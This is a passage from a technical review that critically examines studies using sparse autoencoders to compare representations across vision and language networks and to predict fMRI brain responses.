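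In ResNet50, replacing neurons with codes lowered the soft-matching score at the intermediate layer and raised it at the deep one. In the ViT, it raised the score at both depths. Regression from codes to neurons generally did better than regression from neurons to neurons. Regression from codes to codes did worse in every image pair.

Longon and colleagues explain the matching results by depth. Deeper layers represent more complex properties, which occur in fewer images, and these sparser features are more likely to be stored in superposition. Neurons in deeper layers should therefore mix more features, which gives an SAE more to separate. The simpler features at the intermediate layer of ResNet50 may already be separate enough that the SAE mostly adds reconstruction errors.

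The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues support the link between sparsity and superposition, but the explanation for the intermediate layer still needs to be checked. If most features there had their own neurons in both networks, most neurons would have a near-copy in the other network, and the matching score on neurons would already be close to 1. A much lower score would suggest that the neurons mix features and that the SAE failed to separate them. This could easily happen with low-level features, because an SAE that keeps only a few latents per image is poorly suited to features that are nearly always present, and every patch of a photograph has some colour, brightness and texture.

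The score on codes could also drop at any depth because SAEs trained from different seeds can learn different dictionaries. Comparing two such SAEs trained on the same ResNet50 layer would show how high the score could go.

The ViT's gains could also have a cause other than superposition. Each block of ResNet50 ends by setting each neuron's negative values to zero, which encourages features to line up with individual neurons. A ViT layer instead adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, with no such step at the end. Two ViTs could therefore hold the same features in coordinates that are rotated relative to each other. Matching scores would then be low even if there were fewer features than neurons, and an SAE could raise them by undoing the rotation, as in the earlier example of two neurons that carry a sum and a difference.

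Regression helps separate these explanations because rotating the source does not change the regression's predictions, even with a ridge penalty. The higher scores for predicting neurons from codes must therefore come from something other than a rotation, such as the SAE's nonlinear step. This makes them better evidence for superposition than the ViT's matching scores, although other nonlinear expansions of the neurons might also raise regression scores.

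The drop in the score when codes are compared with codes is harder to reconcile with good codes. In the earlier calculation with random mixing, perfect codes lower this score only if the fraction of features the networks share is smaller than the ratio of neurons to features. With two features per neuron, the score would rise if the networks shared just over half their features, and two seeds of one network presumably share more than that. So either the codes are far from perfect or the superposition is mild. With 1.1 features per neuron, for example, the score would drop unless the networks shared at least 91% of their features.

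These results come from four comparisons, covering two architectures at two depths. The error bars show variation across five folds of the images, so they do not include variation between SAE seeds or between other pairs of networks. Longon and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot inspect how these networks arrange their features, and that the SAEs may be constructing new representations instead of disentangling existing ones.

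### DINO and CLIP with jointly trained codes

Liu and colleagues compared many more layers, from two transformers called DINO and CLIP. DINO learns from images alone, by producing consistent outputs for different views of the same picture, while CLIP learns to match images with their captions. The researchers recorded only the class token, a position that gathers information about the whole image. They used the ImageNet validation set, with 40,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each SAE had twice as many latents as the layer had neurons and kept 64 of them active.

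The paper describes the study as a comparison at corresponding layers, but it reports 630 pairs of layers, which is too many for that. There are exactly 630 ways to choose two layer outputs from 36. If each network has 12 layers, DINO supplies 12 outputs and CLIP supplies 24, since the study recorded two places in each CLIP layer. Only 288 of the pairs would then compare DINO with CLIP. The other 342 would compare two outputs from the same network, where linear prediction is often easy because the residual stream carries activity from layer to layer.

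Each pair gives two points, one for each direction of prediction, for a total of 1,260. For each point, Liu and colleagues predicted the target's activity by ordinary linear regression, once from the source's neurons and once from its code, and correlated the predictions with the real activity. The code did better for most points. The same was true in their positive control, where the target was the SAE's reconstruction of the activity. The 1,260 points are far from independent, since each of the 36 outputs appears in 70 of them.

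The main difficulty is how they trained the codes. They did not train one SAE on each network, as Longon and colleagues did. They trained the two SAEs of each pair together. Let $z_a=\mathrm{TopK}(E_ay_a)$ be the code that encoder $E_a$ computes from network $a$'s activity, let $D_a$ be the matching decoder, and define $z_b$ and $D_b$ in the same way. Up to constant factors, the loss is

$$\mathcal L=\lVert y_a-D_az_a\rVert^2+\lVert y_b-D_bz_b\rVert^2+\lVert y_b-D_bz_a\rVert^2+\lVert y_a-D_az_b\rVert^2.$$

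The first two terms are the usual reconstruction losses. The third trains $E_a$ so that a linear map from $z_a$ predicts the activity of network $b$, and the fourth does the same in the other direction. Liu and colleagues then score the codes by how accurately a linear map from $z_a$ predicts $y_b$, which is almost exactly what the third term optimises.

The comparison is therefore between a linear map and a network with one nonlinear hidden layer, both fitted to the target. The nonlinear network can predict the target better even without superposition. Suppose network $a$ has two neurons, each with its own feature, so there is no superposition, and the two features vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Network $b$ has a neuron that equals the first feature minus the second when this is positive, and 0 otherwise. The best linear prediction of that neuron from network $a$'s neurons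 has a correlation of 0.87 with its real activity. An SAE trained on network $a$ alone needs only two latents, one per neuron, so its code would do no better. Joint training rewards a third latent that computes the difference and sets negative values to zero, which raises the correlation to 1.

The code loses some information because it must describe a whole layer with 64 active values, so a gain is not guaranteed. But the result would be expected if one network's activity depended even slightly nonlinearly on the other's. The same objection applies more strongly to the positive control, because joint training pushes $D_bz_a$ and $D_bz_b$ towards the same activity $y_b$, and $D_bz_b$ is the reconstruction used as the target.

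This score also did not require joint training. Liu and colleagues trained the two SAEs of each synthetic pair independently and used regression because it does not depend on the order of the latents. Applying the same procedure to DINO and CLIP would remove the objection. Alternatively, they could keep the joint loss and add a second hidden layer of the same width without the limit of 64 active values. If that dense layer predicted the target as well as the sparse code does, the gain would come from nonlinear prediction rather than from recovering sparse features.

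### Nearest neighbours across thirty representations

A third study, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026), avoids this problem by training each SAE on only one representation. It used 24 models, six from each of four groups: language models, text embedding models, image models, and models such as CLIP that learn from images and captions together. Models in the last group have separate image and text encoders, so each supplies two representations, which brings the total to 30 representations and 435 pairs. The data came from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions. Image models received each photograph, and text models received its caption.

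To explain why models with different training end up with similar representations, Bangachev and colleagues suggest that models share a sparse list of attributes for each object, but each model encodes those attributes with its own directions and strengths. A model's activity for a picture is then $Az$ plus noise, where the same entries of $z$ are non-zero in every model.

As in the earlier derivation for RSA, the similarity of two pictures is the sum of a contribution from their shared features and interference that depends on the mixing matrix. Suppose each picture has 32 equally strong features and activity of length 1, in a network with 768 neurons and random feature directions. Each shared feature then adds 1/32, or about 0.03, to the similarity, while the interference has a typical size of about 0.04. A single shared feature is too small to distinguish from the interference, but ten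 add 0.31 and stand out. The mixing should therefore preserve a picture's closest neighbours much better than its weaker similarities.

This is one reason Bangachev and colleagues used nearest-neighbour overlap. They drew random samples of 1,000 pictures, compared each picture's 10 nearest neighbours between representations, and averaged the overlap over 10 samples. Two unrelated representations would agree on about 1% of neighbours. They then repeated the measurement on SAE codes.

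Each SAE had 16,384 latents, between 5 and 32 times the number of neurons. The number of active latents was 32 for text models, 64 for models trained on images and captions, and 128 for image models. The researchers used more for images because they reasoned that a photograph contains more information than a one-sentence caption. After training, they deleted latents that fired on more than 10% of the data, which were unlikely to have a single meaning, and those that fired on less than 0.001%, which were probably noise.

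For most pairs of models, the sparse codes shared more neighbours than the neurons did. The gains were most consistent between models of different modalities, such as an image model and a language model. The few exceptions were weak, and most involved two models of the same modality. Overlap sometimes fell between the image encoders of the models trained on captions, and it rose little between language models, where the overlap for neurons was already very high.

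Bangachev and colleagues argue that similar models have similar dictionaries, so they produce similar interference and their neuron activations already score as similar. The SAE then has little deflation of the score to remove, and its own errors can outweigh the benefit. The pattern across modalities fits this explanation well, but it also fits the simpler explanation that pairs with high scores have less room to improve.

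The masked autoencoders are image models that learn by filling in hidden patches of a picture. When neighbours are computed from neurons, theirs match those of other models unusually poorly. Using sparse codes instead removes most of that gap. If the codes are faithful, the masked autoencoders share many more features with other models than one would infer from their neurons.

But the codes had two advantages over the neurons that have nothing to do with superposition. First, each SAE subtracts an offset, initially equal to the mean activity, before encoding, whereas the comparison uses the neurons as they are. In a separate experiment, Bangachev and colleagues found that subtracting the mean from the neurons and rescaling the result increased alignment for all pairs of models. Second, deleting common latents from the codes removes broad properties on which an image model and a text model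 might well differ, and the neurons received no equivalent treatment. Both steps could matter a great deal for a model whose activity has a few dominant directions, which may be true of the masked autoencoders. Comparing the codes with centred neurons would show how much of the gain remains.

The result also depends on the number of neighbours. With 100 neighbours instead of 10, overlap consistently fell when codes replaced neurons. Bangachev and colleagues argue that 100 neighbours out of 1,000 pictures reflect fairly global geometry, and that models resemble one another only in their local neighbourhoods. That would explain low overlap with 100 neighbours, but not why overlap is lower for the codes than for the neurons they were computed from.

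A likely reason is that sparse codes contain almost no information about weak similarities. If 16,384 latents fired independently and equally often, with 32 active per caption, a caption would share at least one latent with only about 60 of the other 999. The rest would tie at a similarity of exactly zero, so at least 40 of the 100 places in its list would be arbitrary. Real latents differ in frequency, which creates more overlaps, but the problem remains for captions whose active latents are rare. The image models use 128 active latents, for which the same calculation gives more than 600 captions or pictures sharing a latent, so ties cannot explain a drop between two image models.

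Bangachev and colleagues also computed CKA and related scores on the codes, but chose not to interpret them because latents are never negative and few are active at once, and both properties distort CKA. When values cannot be negative, the average code is far from zero, and pictures with stronger latents overall have codes further along the direction of that average. Subtracting each latent's mean does not remove this variation in strength. If cluttered pictures produce stronger codes in both networks, the two networks' tables of similarities between pictures will partly match even if no latent in one corresponds to a latent in the other.

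Sparsity and width add a second distortion. Two pictures rarely activate the same latents, so each picture is similar to almost nothing but itself, and the table of similarities is nearly diagonal. All nearly diagonal tables resemble one another. For 1,000 pictures, two unrelated codes would have a CKA of about 0.94 if each had 16,384 uncorrelated latents that fire equally often, and 0.43 if each had 768 uncorrelated neurons of equal variance. A version of CKA that leaves out the diagonal removes this distortion, but not the one caused by overall strength. Halving the number of latents to 8,192 made no appreciable difference to any of the results on COCO.

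Bangachev and colleagues also tested whether the latents themselves correspond across models. They paired the latents of two models one to one to maximize the overall cosine similarity between the two tables of codes. They then shuffled the objects in one table, so that each picture's code lined up with the code of an unrelated caption, and found the best pairing again. The score for the unshuffled tables exceeded the average shuffled score by thousands of standard deviations.

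This shuffle test rules out chance, including any agreement that comes only from non-negative values or from choosing the best of many pairings. It does not measure how much the models share, because a score over thousands of latents and a large dataset barely changes from one shuffle to the next. If its standard deviation were 0.00001, a difference of 0.02 would be 2,000 standard deviations. There is also no matching test on neurons, so the result cannot show that latents correspond better than neurons do.

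### One dictionary for several networks

When researchers train a separate SAE for each network, they have to match the latents afterwards, and differences between training runs make the match worse. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by giving several networks a single list of latents. Each network has its own encoder into the shared code and its own decoder out of it. Latent 500, for example, has a different direction in every network but is meant to stand for the same feature in all of them.

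At each training step, the procedure picks one network at random, encodes its activity for a batch of images, and uses every network's decoder to rebuild that network's activity for the same images. The loss adds up all the reconstruction errors. With $M$ networks and network $i$ as the source, it is

$$\mathcal L=\sum_{j=1}^{M}\lVert y_j-D_j\,\mathrm{TopK}(E_iy_i)\rVert,$$

leaving out the encoder's offset and normalisation. The step then updates only the encoder and decoder of network $i$. Decoder $j$ thus learns from network $j$'s own codes, while each encoder has to learn codes that all the decoders can use. The joint loss of Liu and colleagues has the same form for two networks, except that it includes every encoder at once.

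Thasarathan and colleagues trained a shared code of 6,144 latents on the final layers of three image models: DINOv2, a successor to DINO; SigLIP, which is trained on images and captions; and a ViT trained to classify ImageNet. They used image patches instead of class tokens and resampled DINOv2's patches so that patches from all three networks covered the same image regions. Codes computed from one network's activity could partly reconstruct the activity of the others, so the shared latents carry information across networks. The table gives their main measurements for each network.

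| Network | Variance explained by a separate SAE | Variance explained by the shared code | Share of firings in which all three networks fire | Shared latents with a match in a separate SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | About 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 26% |
| SigLIP | About 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 23% |
| ViT | About 0.7 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 38% |

The fourth column measures sharing most directly. It shows how often a latent that fires on a patch in one network also fires on that patch in both of the others. For about the first hundred latents, ranked by their contribution to reconstruction, this proportion is between 50% and 80%, and it declines gradually after that. Thasarathan and colleagues also measured how evenly each latent's firings are spread over the three networks, on a scale from 0 to 1. More than 1,000 latents were at the top of the scale, and a second group lay around 0.6, close to the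 value of 0.63 for a latent that fires equally often in two networks and never in the third. This measure is weaker evidence of sharing, because a latent could score 1 by firing equally often in all three networks on entirely different patches.

They conclude that the most important latents are also the most universal, because a latent's contribution to reconstruction correlates with how often it fires for all three networks together. The correlation is 0.63 overall and 0.89 among latents with more than 1,000 joint firings. Part of it arises because a latent that fires often has more chances to fire jointly and also has a higher average value, which they use to compute its contribution. It would be better to correlate importance with the share of a latent's firings that are joint than with the number of joint firings.

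A shared code makes networks easier to compare because researchers don't have to search for matching latents, and the two networks cannot end up with different levels of detail, such as "blue" in one dictionary and "blue square" in the other. Researchers can also examine how networks differ on the same latent. Thasarathan and colleagues generated, for each network, an image that strongly activates a chosen latent, and found that low-level patterns such as curves appeared at a larger scale for DINOv2. Latents that fire in only one network suggest features specific to that network. DINOv2 had some for converging perspective lines and tilted scenes, and one SigLIP latent responded both to star shapes and to the word "star".

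The method also favours shared features. With three networks, a latent for a feature that all of them represent can reduce nine reconstruction errors, one for each combination of source and target, while a latent for a private feature reduces only one. When the number of latents is limited, training will therefore tend to drop private features first, unless they are much stronger or more common. Thasarathan and colleagues acknowledge this selection pressure, and the lower explained variance in the table is consistent with some loss of private features. The latents found only in DINOv2 and SigLIP show that some private features remain, but counting these latents does not give a fair estimate of how many private features the networks have.

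Thasarathan and colleagues compared jointly trained SAEs with separately trained ones, counting two latents as a match when their directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5. The share of matches was low, which they interpret as a sign that joint training finds features that separate training misses. But two ordinary SAEs trained on the same network also differ in many of their latents. Without measuring how often two such SAEs match, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from sharing the code.

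Shared latents may hide a difference between networks. Suppose network $a$ represents roads but not wheels, and network $b$ represents wheels but not roads. Each appears in 5% of images, and 60% of the images with one also contain the other. A single latent could stand for roads in $a$ and wheels in $b$. Because most images with a road also contain a wheel, using that latent to reconstruct the other network's activity gives a smaller error than leaving the wheel out, and it takes one dictionary entry instead of two. On 60% of the images where the latent fires in one network, it would also fire in the other. That is within the range of the most consistent latents in the three-network study, although the two networks share neither feature.

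A shared code is therefore better for finding candidate features that networks may have in common than for measuring how many they share. To use it as a measurement, researchers would first need to know its bias, which they could estimate, for instance, by testing it on synthetic networks with correlated features and a known degree of overlap. If the number of shared latents stayed high as the true overlap fell, the method would be measuring how well the networks predict each other rather than which features they share.

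## Predicting brain responses from sparse codes

Brain recordings are noisier than network activity, so even a perfect model of the brain would not predict them exactly. Each measurement also pools many nerve cells, and nobody has a list of the features the brain represents. Most studies therefore use sparse codes only for the artificial network. They replace its neurons with SAE latents and test how well those latents predict the brain's responses.

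### The Natural Scenes Dataset and the noise ceiling

The vision studies below all use the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), a collection of functional MRI (fMRI) recordings from eight people. fMRI measures the changes in blood oxygen that follow nerve activity. It gives one value per voxel, here a cube of brain tissue 1.8 mm wide. The NSD scanner had a field strength of 7 tesla, compared with 3 tesla for many research scanners.

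Each person saw 9,000–10,000 different photographs from COCO, the collection that Bangachev and colleagues also used, over 30 to 40 sessions. Each photograph stayed on the screen for three seconds while the person looked at its centre and reported whether it had appeared before. All eight people saw the same 1,000 photographs, and the rest differed from person to person. The researchers planned to show every photograph three times, but only four people completed all the showings.

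Longon and colleagues used data from those four people. They took estimates of each voxel's response to each showing, standardised them within each session and averaged them across the three showings. They kept only the 7,000–9,000 voxels per person in the higher-level ventral stream, a broad region on the underside of the brain that includes areas responding strongly to faces, places or written words.

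Averaging three showings reduces the noise but does not remove it. Suppose a voxel's true response varies across photographs with variance $\sigma_s^2$, and each showing adds independent noise with variance $\sigma_n^2$. After averaging $n$ showings, the highest correlation that any model can expect is

$$r_{\max}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_n^2/n}}.$$

This limit is the voxel's noise ceiling. If the standard deviation of the true response is 0.4 times that of the noise, the ceiling is 0.37 for a single showing and 0.57 for the average of three. A model with a correlation of 0.40 with that average would reach 70% of the ceiling.

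Researchers usually divide a model's score by the noise ceiling, but in different ways. Longon and colleagues divide the raw score by the person's mean ceiling over all voxels. Others divide voxel by voxel and then average. Suppose one voxel has a ceiling of 0.8 and another a ceiling of 0.2, and a model reaches correlations of 0.4 and 0.2. The first method gives 0.60 and the second gives 0.75. Normalised scores from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable. Within one study that uses the first method, dividing by the ceiling doesn't change a relative gain, because the ceiling cancels.

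### Two image networks and four people

Longon and colleagues used torchvision's standard ImageNet versions of ResNet50 and ViT-B/16. They recorded activations from the last block before the classifier, at the central image position for ResNet50 and at the class token for the ViT. For each network, they fitted three ridge regressions to predict voxel responses from the neurons, the latents of a trained SAE, and the latents of an SAE with random weights. They scored each regression by the correlation between predicted and actual responses on held-out photographs, using five-fold cross-validation. The random SAE tests whether extra width and a nonlinear step are enough to raise this score.

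For the first person, replacing neurons with trained latents raised the score by 13.9% for ResNet50 and by 3.5% for the ViT. Longon and colleagues do not specify whether these are relative gains or percentage points, but "a 13.9% increase in linear predictivity" most naturally describes a relative gain. On that reading, if ResNet50's neurons had a normalised score of 0.40, for example, its latents would score about 0.46. Longon and colleagues show the actual scores only in a bar chart. They do the same for the other three people, whose pattern they describe as highly consistent with the first person's.

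That consistency makes it unlikely that the result depends on one unusual brain, but it is weaker evidence that the result would hold with other SAEs. All four comparisons used the same two networks, with one trained SAE per network, and SAEs trained from other seeds might have given different gains.

The earlier model of random mixing gives a rough idea of how much superposition the gains imply. In that model, if $m$ neurons encode $l$ features, perfect codes score $\sqrt{l/m}$ times as high as neurons, however many features the two systems share. The noise ceiling of the voxels multiplies both scores, so it doesn't change this ratio.

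ResNet50's ratio of 1.139 corresponds to 1.3 features per neuron, which would be about 2,700 features in its 2,048 neurons. The ViT's ratio of 1.035 corresponds to 1.07 features per neuron, or about 820 in its 768. This is far less superposition than the usual motivation for SAEs suggests. If the latents lost a fifth of the variance that perfect codes would predict, the estimates would rise only to 1.6 and 1.3 features per neuron. The model assumes that all features vary equally, but a network could also hold thousands of rare features that hardly affect the voxels, and this test would not detect them.

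Replacing neurons with SAE latents improves predictions more for ResNet50 than for the ViT, by enough that it could change which network looks more like the brain. If the ViT's neurons scored up to 10% higher than ResNet50's, ResNet50 would still score higher once latents were used. This reversal could correct for neurons that understated what ResNet50 shares with the brain, or it could be a new error caused by ResNet50's SAE being better trained. Voxel predictions alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations, and the experiment compares only two networks.

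### What the voxels can and cannot show

Longon and colleagues conclude that the SAE's features are "more neurally plausible" than the original neurons. Better prediction is some support for this, since the SAEs were not trained on brain data. But the regression can combine thousands of latents to predict each voxel, so a latent could improve the prediction without matching anything that nerve cells represent.

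Because no SAE is applied to the brain data, the score measures how well a weighted sum of latents predicts each voxel, not how many features the network and brain share. As in the synthetic tests, a network with only the most common features could score almost as well as one with all of them.

Pooling makes the evidence even harder to interpret, because each voxel combines the activity of hundreds of thousands of nerve cells. If half of its active cells respond only to faces and half only to text, the voxel responds to both, although no single cell does. Conversely, cells that each mix many features in different ways could produce a voxel dominated by the one feature they share. Better voxel predictions are therefore, at most, evidence about superposition in the artificial network. Longon and colleagues acknowledge that they leave open whether brains use superposition.

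The dense baseline was also weak. The last block of ResNet50 has a 7 × 7 grid of positions, and the regression used only one of the 49. The SAE received the same activity, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But the SAE's gain might come partly from making a single position easier to read, which might not help a regression that uses the whole grid. The ViT's class token has a similar limitation. By the last layer, it is specialized for sorting pictures into ImageNet categories, and another layer might predict the ventral stream better.

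### How well dense features predict the same voxels

The results of Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* give an idea of what a stronger baseline achieves. They chose the best layer for each brain region by cross-validation on the training photographs, then fitted a ridge regression from that layer's full activity at every position. They trained on about 9,000 photographs unique to each person and tested on the 1,000 that everyone saw. The normalised correlation on NSD averaged 0.693 across 28 regions and all eight people.

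ResNet50's neurons would already have to score about 0.61 for a 13.9% gain to bring its latents up to that level. This is only a rough guide, because the regions and the normalisation differ between the studies. The missing absolute scores matter because sparse codes could gain a lot from a low starting score and still do worse than an ordinary regression on dense features.

Changing the readout can matter as much as changing the features. Gokce and colleagues added a small attention module, shared across all eight people, that learns which parts of the image to draw on. With dense features, this raised the score from 0.693 to 0.724, a relative gain of 4.5%, and used about a tenth of the parameters. The same module fitted separately to each person scored only 0.678. The ViT's 3.5% gain from sparse codes is smaller than the 4.5% gain from changing the readout, but it is not negligible by the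 standards of the field. Training a small ViT further on brain recordings raised its NSD score only from 0.693 to 0.700.

Chen, Ahn and Tsao (2026) directly compare sparse and dense features in *Prototypes of the Mind*, using DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2. From the network's activity, they describe each part of an image as a weighted combination of at most 128 out of 1,000 learned "prototypes". A linear map then predicts voxel responses. They tested eight regions selective for faces, bodies, places or words. The table shows their averages beside those of Gokce and colleagues.

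| Source | Features | Readout | Correlation | Share of noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | DINOv3, dense | Linear | 0.338 | 0.60 |
| Chen and colleagues | DINOv3, sparse prototypes | Learned attention, then linear | 0.394 | 0.70 |
| Chen and colleagues, citing Adeli, Sun and Kriegeskorte | DINOv2, dense | Nonlinear transformer | 0.448 | 0.79 |
| Gokce and colleagues | Dense | Linear, all positions | Not given | 0.69 |
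| Gokce and colleagues | Dense | Attention shared across people | Not given | 0.72 |

The prototypes improved prediction in all eight regions for three networks, with an average relative gain of 17% for DINOv3, 14% for a convolutional version of it and 10% for JEPA. This is the most consistent evidence that a sparse description can predict the visual cortex better than the dense features it came from.

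But the prototypes differ from an SAE's latents in ways that could account for the gain. Before the sparse step, four layers of attention combine information from different parts of the image, and they are trained to predict the next part rather than reconstruct the current one. After the sparse step, another learned component sets the weight of each position. Both can help predict voxels even if the original network has no superposition. The largest relative gains, 22% to 29%, were in a word-selective area. Text usually fills a small part of a photograph, so learning which positions to weight could be particularly helpful for that area.

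The prototypes also had an advantage because Chen and colleagues learned them from COCO, the source of the NSD photographs, which may have tuned them to the kind of scene in the test. Longon and colleagues trained their SAEs on ImageNet, so their result does not have this problem. To isolate the effect of sparsity, one could keep the attention layers, the position weights and the COCO training, and remove only the step that discards all but 128 prototypes.

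Some earlier work found that gains in object recognition eventually stop improving predictions of the brain. Longon and colleagues speculate that superposition might also explain this, if the best networks have more of it. Liu and colleagues suggested roughly the opposite, that larger networks compress their features less and predict the brain better for that reason. In Gokce and colleagues' data, brain scores flatten as networks train on more images, but they continue to rise with recognition accuracy even among the more accurate networks, with a correlation of about 0.7, which leaves less to explain. Training an SAE on each network in such a series would test both ideas, since the gain from sparse codes should grow with accuracy if Longon and colleagues are right and shrink with size if Liu and colleagues are.

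### Matching single SAE units to voxels

A regression score does not show whether any one latent resembles any one voxel. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, looked for such pairs with a method called SAE-BrainMap. They used all eight NSD participants and six image models, including two versions of CLIP and a masked autoencoder. They trained an SAE on every layer of each model, with 16 times as many latents as the layer has neurons. For each voxel, they then found the latent whose responses to the photographs were most similar to the voxel's, measured by the cosine similarity of standardised responses, which is the same as their correlation.

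The best pair reached a similarity of 0.76, the maximum over all voxels, models, layers and units for one person. The maxima for the other seven people ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. The average voxel's best match was only 0.24, which corresponds to about 6% of the voxel's variance. Part of the remaining variance is noise, since these similarities are not corrected for the noise ceiling. The four people who completed every session averaged 0.26, compared with 0.23 for the other four.

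With so many candidates, the best match will correlate somewhat with a voxel by chance. Each transformer layer supplies 12,288 units, so the five transformers together supply more than 700,000. If none of these were related to the voxel, the best would still reach a correlation of about 0.05 over 9,000 photographs, so chance explains little of the 0.24. But beating chance doesn't show that the SAE's directions match voxels better than arbitrary directions in the same layer would. If 50 equally strong dimensions carried nearly all of a layer's variance, the best of 12,288 random, untrained directions would achieve about half the correlation of a regression on the whole layer.

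The comparison also omits the sparse step, because Mao and colleagues used each unit's value before the SAE sets negative values to zero. At that point a unit is only a weighted sum of the layer's neurons plus a constant, so an ordinary regression from those neurons, fitted to the same photographs, would match a voxel at least as well. The similarities show that some directions in these networks resemble voxel responses, but not that sparse coding brings out anything a linear map would miss.

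For comparison, Mao and colleagues report the predictions of a trained brain encoder, a model that maps a network's activity to voxels. The encoder averaged 0.34 across all models, above the 0.24 of single SAE units. For the CLIP version of ResNet50, however, the encoder averaged 0.19 and the single units 0.23. A well-fitted linear encoder with access to the same activity could have reproduced the best unit's activity, so this encoder was probably a weak fit. Selection may also have helped the units, if the encoder was tested on new photographs while the units could be chosen and scored on the same ones. Mao and colleagues do not compare the SAE units with the best-matching single neurons, so the effect of replacing neurons with SAE units remains unknown.

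In SAE-BrainMap, units that matched voxels in a face area responded most strongly to pictures of faces, and the same held for bodies, places, words and food. Mao and colleagues also tested whether voxels with similar encoder weights were matched to similar SAE directions. The CLIP transformer had the highest average match to voxels (0.233) but the lowest agreement on this test (0.19), while the masked autoencoder had the highest (0.50). So a model can match individual voxels well without reproducing the relations between them, at least as the encoder describes those relations.

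### Language models and the language areas

Studies of language have compared sparse and dense features more directly. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, used fMRI recordings of eight people who each listened to about six hours of stories. They trained SAEs on GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.1-8B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and used ridge regression to predict voxel responses in the brain's language areas. The table gives the average correlations at each model's best layer.

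| Features | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Dense activity | 0.310 | 0.341 |
| All SAE latents | 0.304 | 0.335 |
| SAE latents with a semantic meaning | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| The same number of random latents | 0.198 | 0.217 |
| Principal components of the dense activity | 0.251 | Not given |

The complete dense activity scored 0.310, higher than both the semantic latents (0.285) and principal component analysis (PCA, 0.251), which re-expresses the activity along the directions of greatest variance. Guo and colleagues emphasise the semantic latents' advantage over PCA. That advantage is real, but they kept only the leading components, which discards information and makes PCA a poor stand-in for the dense features. The complete dense activity also beat the full set of latents in all eight people, by 0.004 to 0.008. Dictionaries of other sizes and sparsity levels did not close the gap,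 and the best of them reached 0.305.

The 0.304 is ambiguous because Guo and colleagues also describe it as the score of the activity rebuilt by the SAE. Rebuilt activity is dense again, so a regression on it would not benefit from the sparse step. The semantic score does come from latents, but it is not evidence that they predict better.

Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, reached a similar result with a 7-tesla scanner and very different material. Eight people heard 200 unrelated sentences three times each. The network was Gemma 2 2B, with two ready-made SAEs. One was a JumpReLU SAE, a standard design in which a latent fires only above a learned threshold. The other was a Matryoshka SAE, which orders its latents in nested groups so that the first gives a coarse description of the network's activity and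 later ones add detail.

For each voxel, they selected a small set of latents with Lasso, a regression whose penalty sets most weights to exactly zero, and then refitted those latents with ridge regression. They also included each sentence's average surprisal, which measures how improbable its words are under the language model. The Matryoshka latents predicted voxels about as well as the dense activity did, and the JumpReLU latents did somewhat worse. Two SAEs for the same layer of the same network can thus give different scores, so anyone who ranks networks by their sparse codes would have to make sure the SAEs are equally good.

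An earlier paper, *Disentangling Superpositions* (Zeng and Gallant, 2025), uses word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words. It turns each embedding into a longer, sparse and non-negative list of "concept atoms". On recordings of people listening to stories, these atoms matched dense models at predicting brain responses. Lepori and colleagues found that their latents, which take the surrounding sentence into account, predicted better than these atoms.

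None of these language studies supports the idea that superposition substantially lowers regression scores against the brain. Lepori and colleagues applied the SAE to each token and then averaged over the sentence, which should even have favoured the sparse codes. Their average keeps a separate total for every latent, while the dense average has only 2,304 numbers to hold the same information.

The amount of data may explain part of this. With 200 sentences and five-fold cross-validation, each regression had 2,304 neurons as inputs and only 160 sentences for training. A weighted sum of that many neurons can generally fit any pattern over 160 sentences, so a nonlinear step can only make some patterns easier to learn. This explanation doesn't apply to Guo and colleagues, who had roughly 10,800 time points per person and only 1,600 neurons in GPT-2 XL.

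The predictable part of the signal depends on few features, which may matter more. Lepori and colleagues found that the models for language areas relied mainly on the first 128 of the Matryoshka SAE's roughly 32,000 latents, and these 128 carry the most general information. If superposition mostly obscures rare and specific features, removing it will hardly affect a score that depends on common ones. For some voxels, surprisal alone predicted responses as well as surprisal combined with either the latents or the dense activity, so a high score on those voxels is almost no evidence of how many features the network and the brain share.

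### What sparse codes make readable

In studies of language, sparse codes have mainly helped with interpretation. In the cat, wheel and text example, suppose that a voxel responds only to cats. The best linear prediction from the neurons of System 1 rises by 0.67 for a cat and falls by 0.33 for a wheel or for text. A reader of those weights would wrongly conclude that wheels suppress the voxel. A regression on ideal sparse codes would put a weight of 1 on the cat and 0 on the rest. *Disentangling Superpositions* argues more generally that when an embedding has fewer dimensions than features, different combinations of features produce the same predicted response, so it is impossible to tell from the weights which ones a voxel responds to.

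Guo and colleagues tested whether the latents produce a map of the brain consistent with earlier neuroscience. They drew on three earlier research programmes to make ten predictions about which of five language regions respond to which of five kinds of meaning, such as emotion or location. Seven of the 25 possible combinations showed a reliable effect, and six of those seven were among the ten predictions. The probability of so much agreement by chance is about 0.007. The rank correlation with the predicted map was 0.72 for latents and 0.38 for principal components.

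Their evidence that the semantic latents are necessary is less clear. Replacing those latents with their average values reportedly reduced the explained variance by 0.14, although the full model explained only 0.092. The drop can exceed the total only if the altered predictions are worse than a constant guess, which may be because the regression no longer suits its input. They got a more reliable estimate of how well the non-semantic latents predict brain responses on their own by fitting a new regression to them, which gave a correlation of 0.189 instead of 0.304.

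Lepori and colleagues used latents to describe voxels that earlier analyses had left unexplained. They found a group of voxels whose responses depended on latents for people, emotions and pronouns, then searched for the same profile elsewhere in the brain. Of the voxels that matched the profile, 80% lay in an area that other researchers associate with thinking about other people's minds, compared with 23% of voxels that the same latents predicted well but with a different profile. They had not used location to choose the voxels, so this agreement is good evidence that the profile is meaningful.

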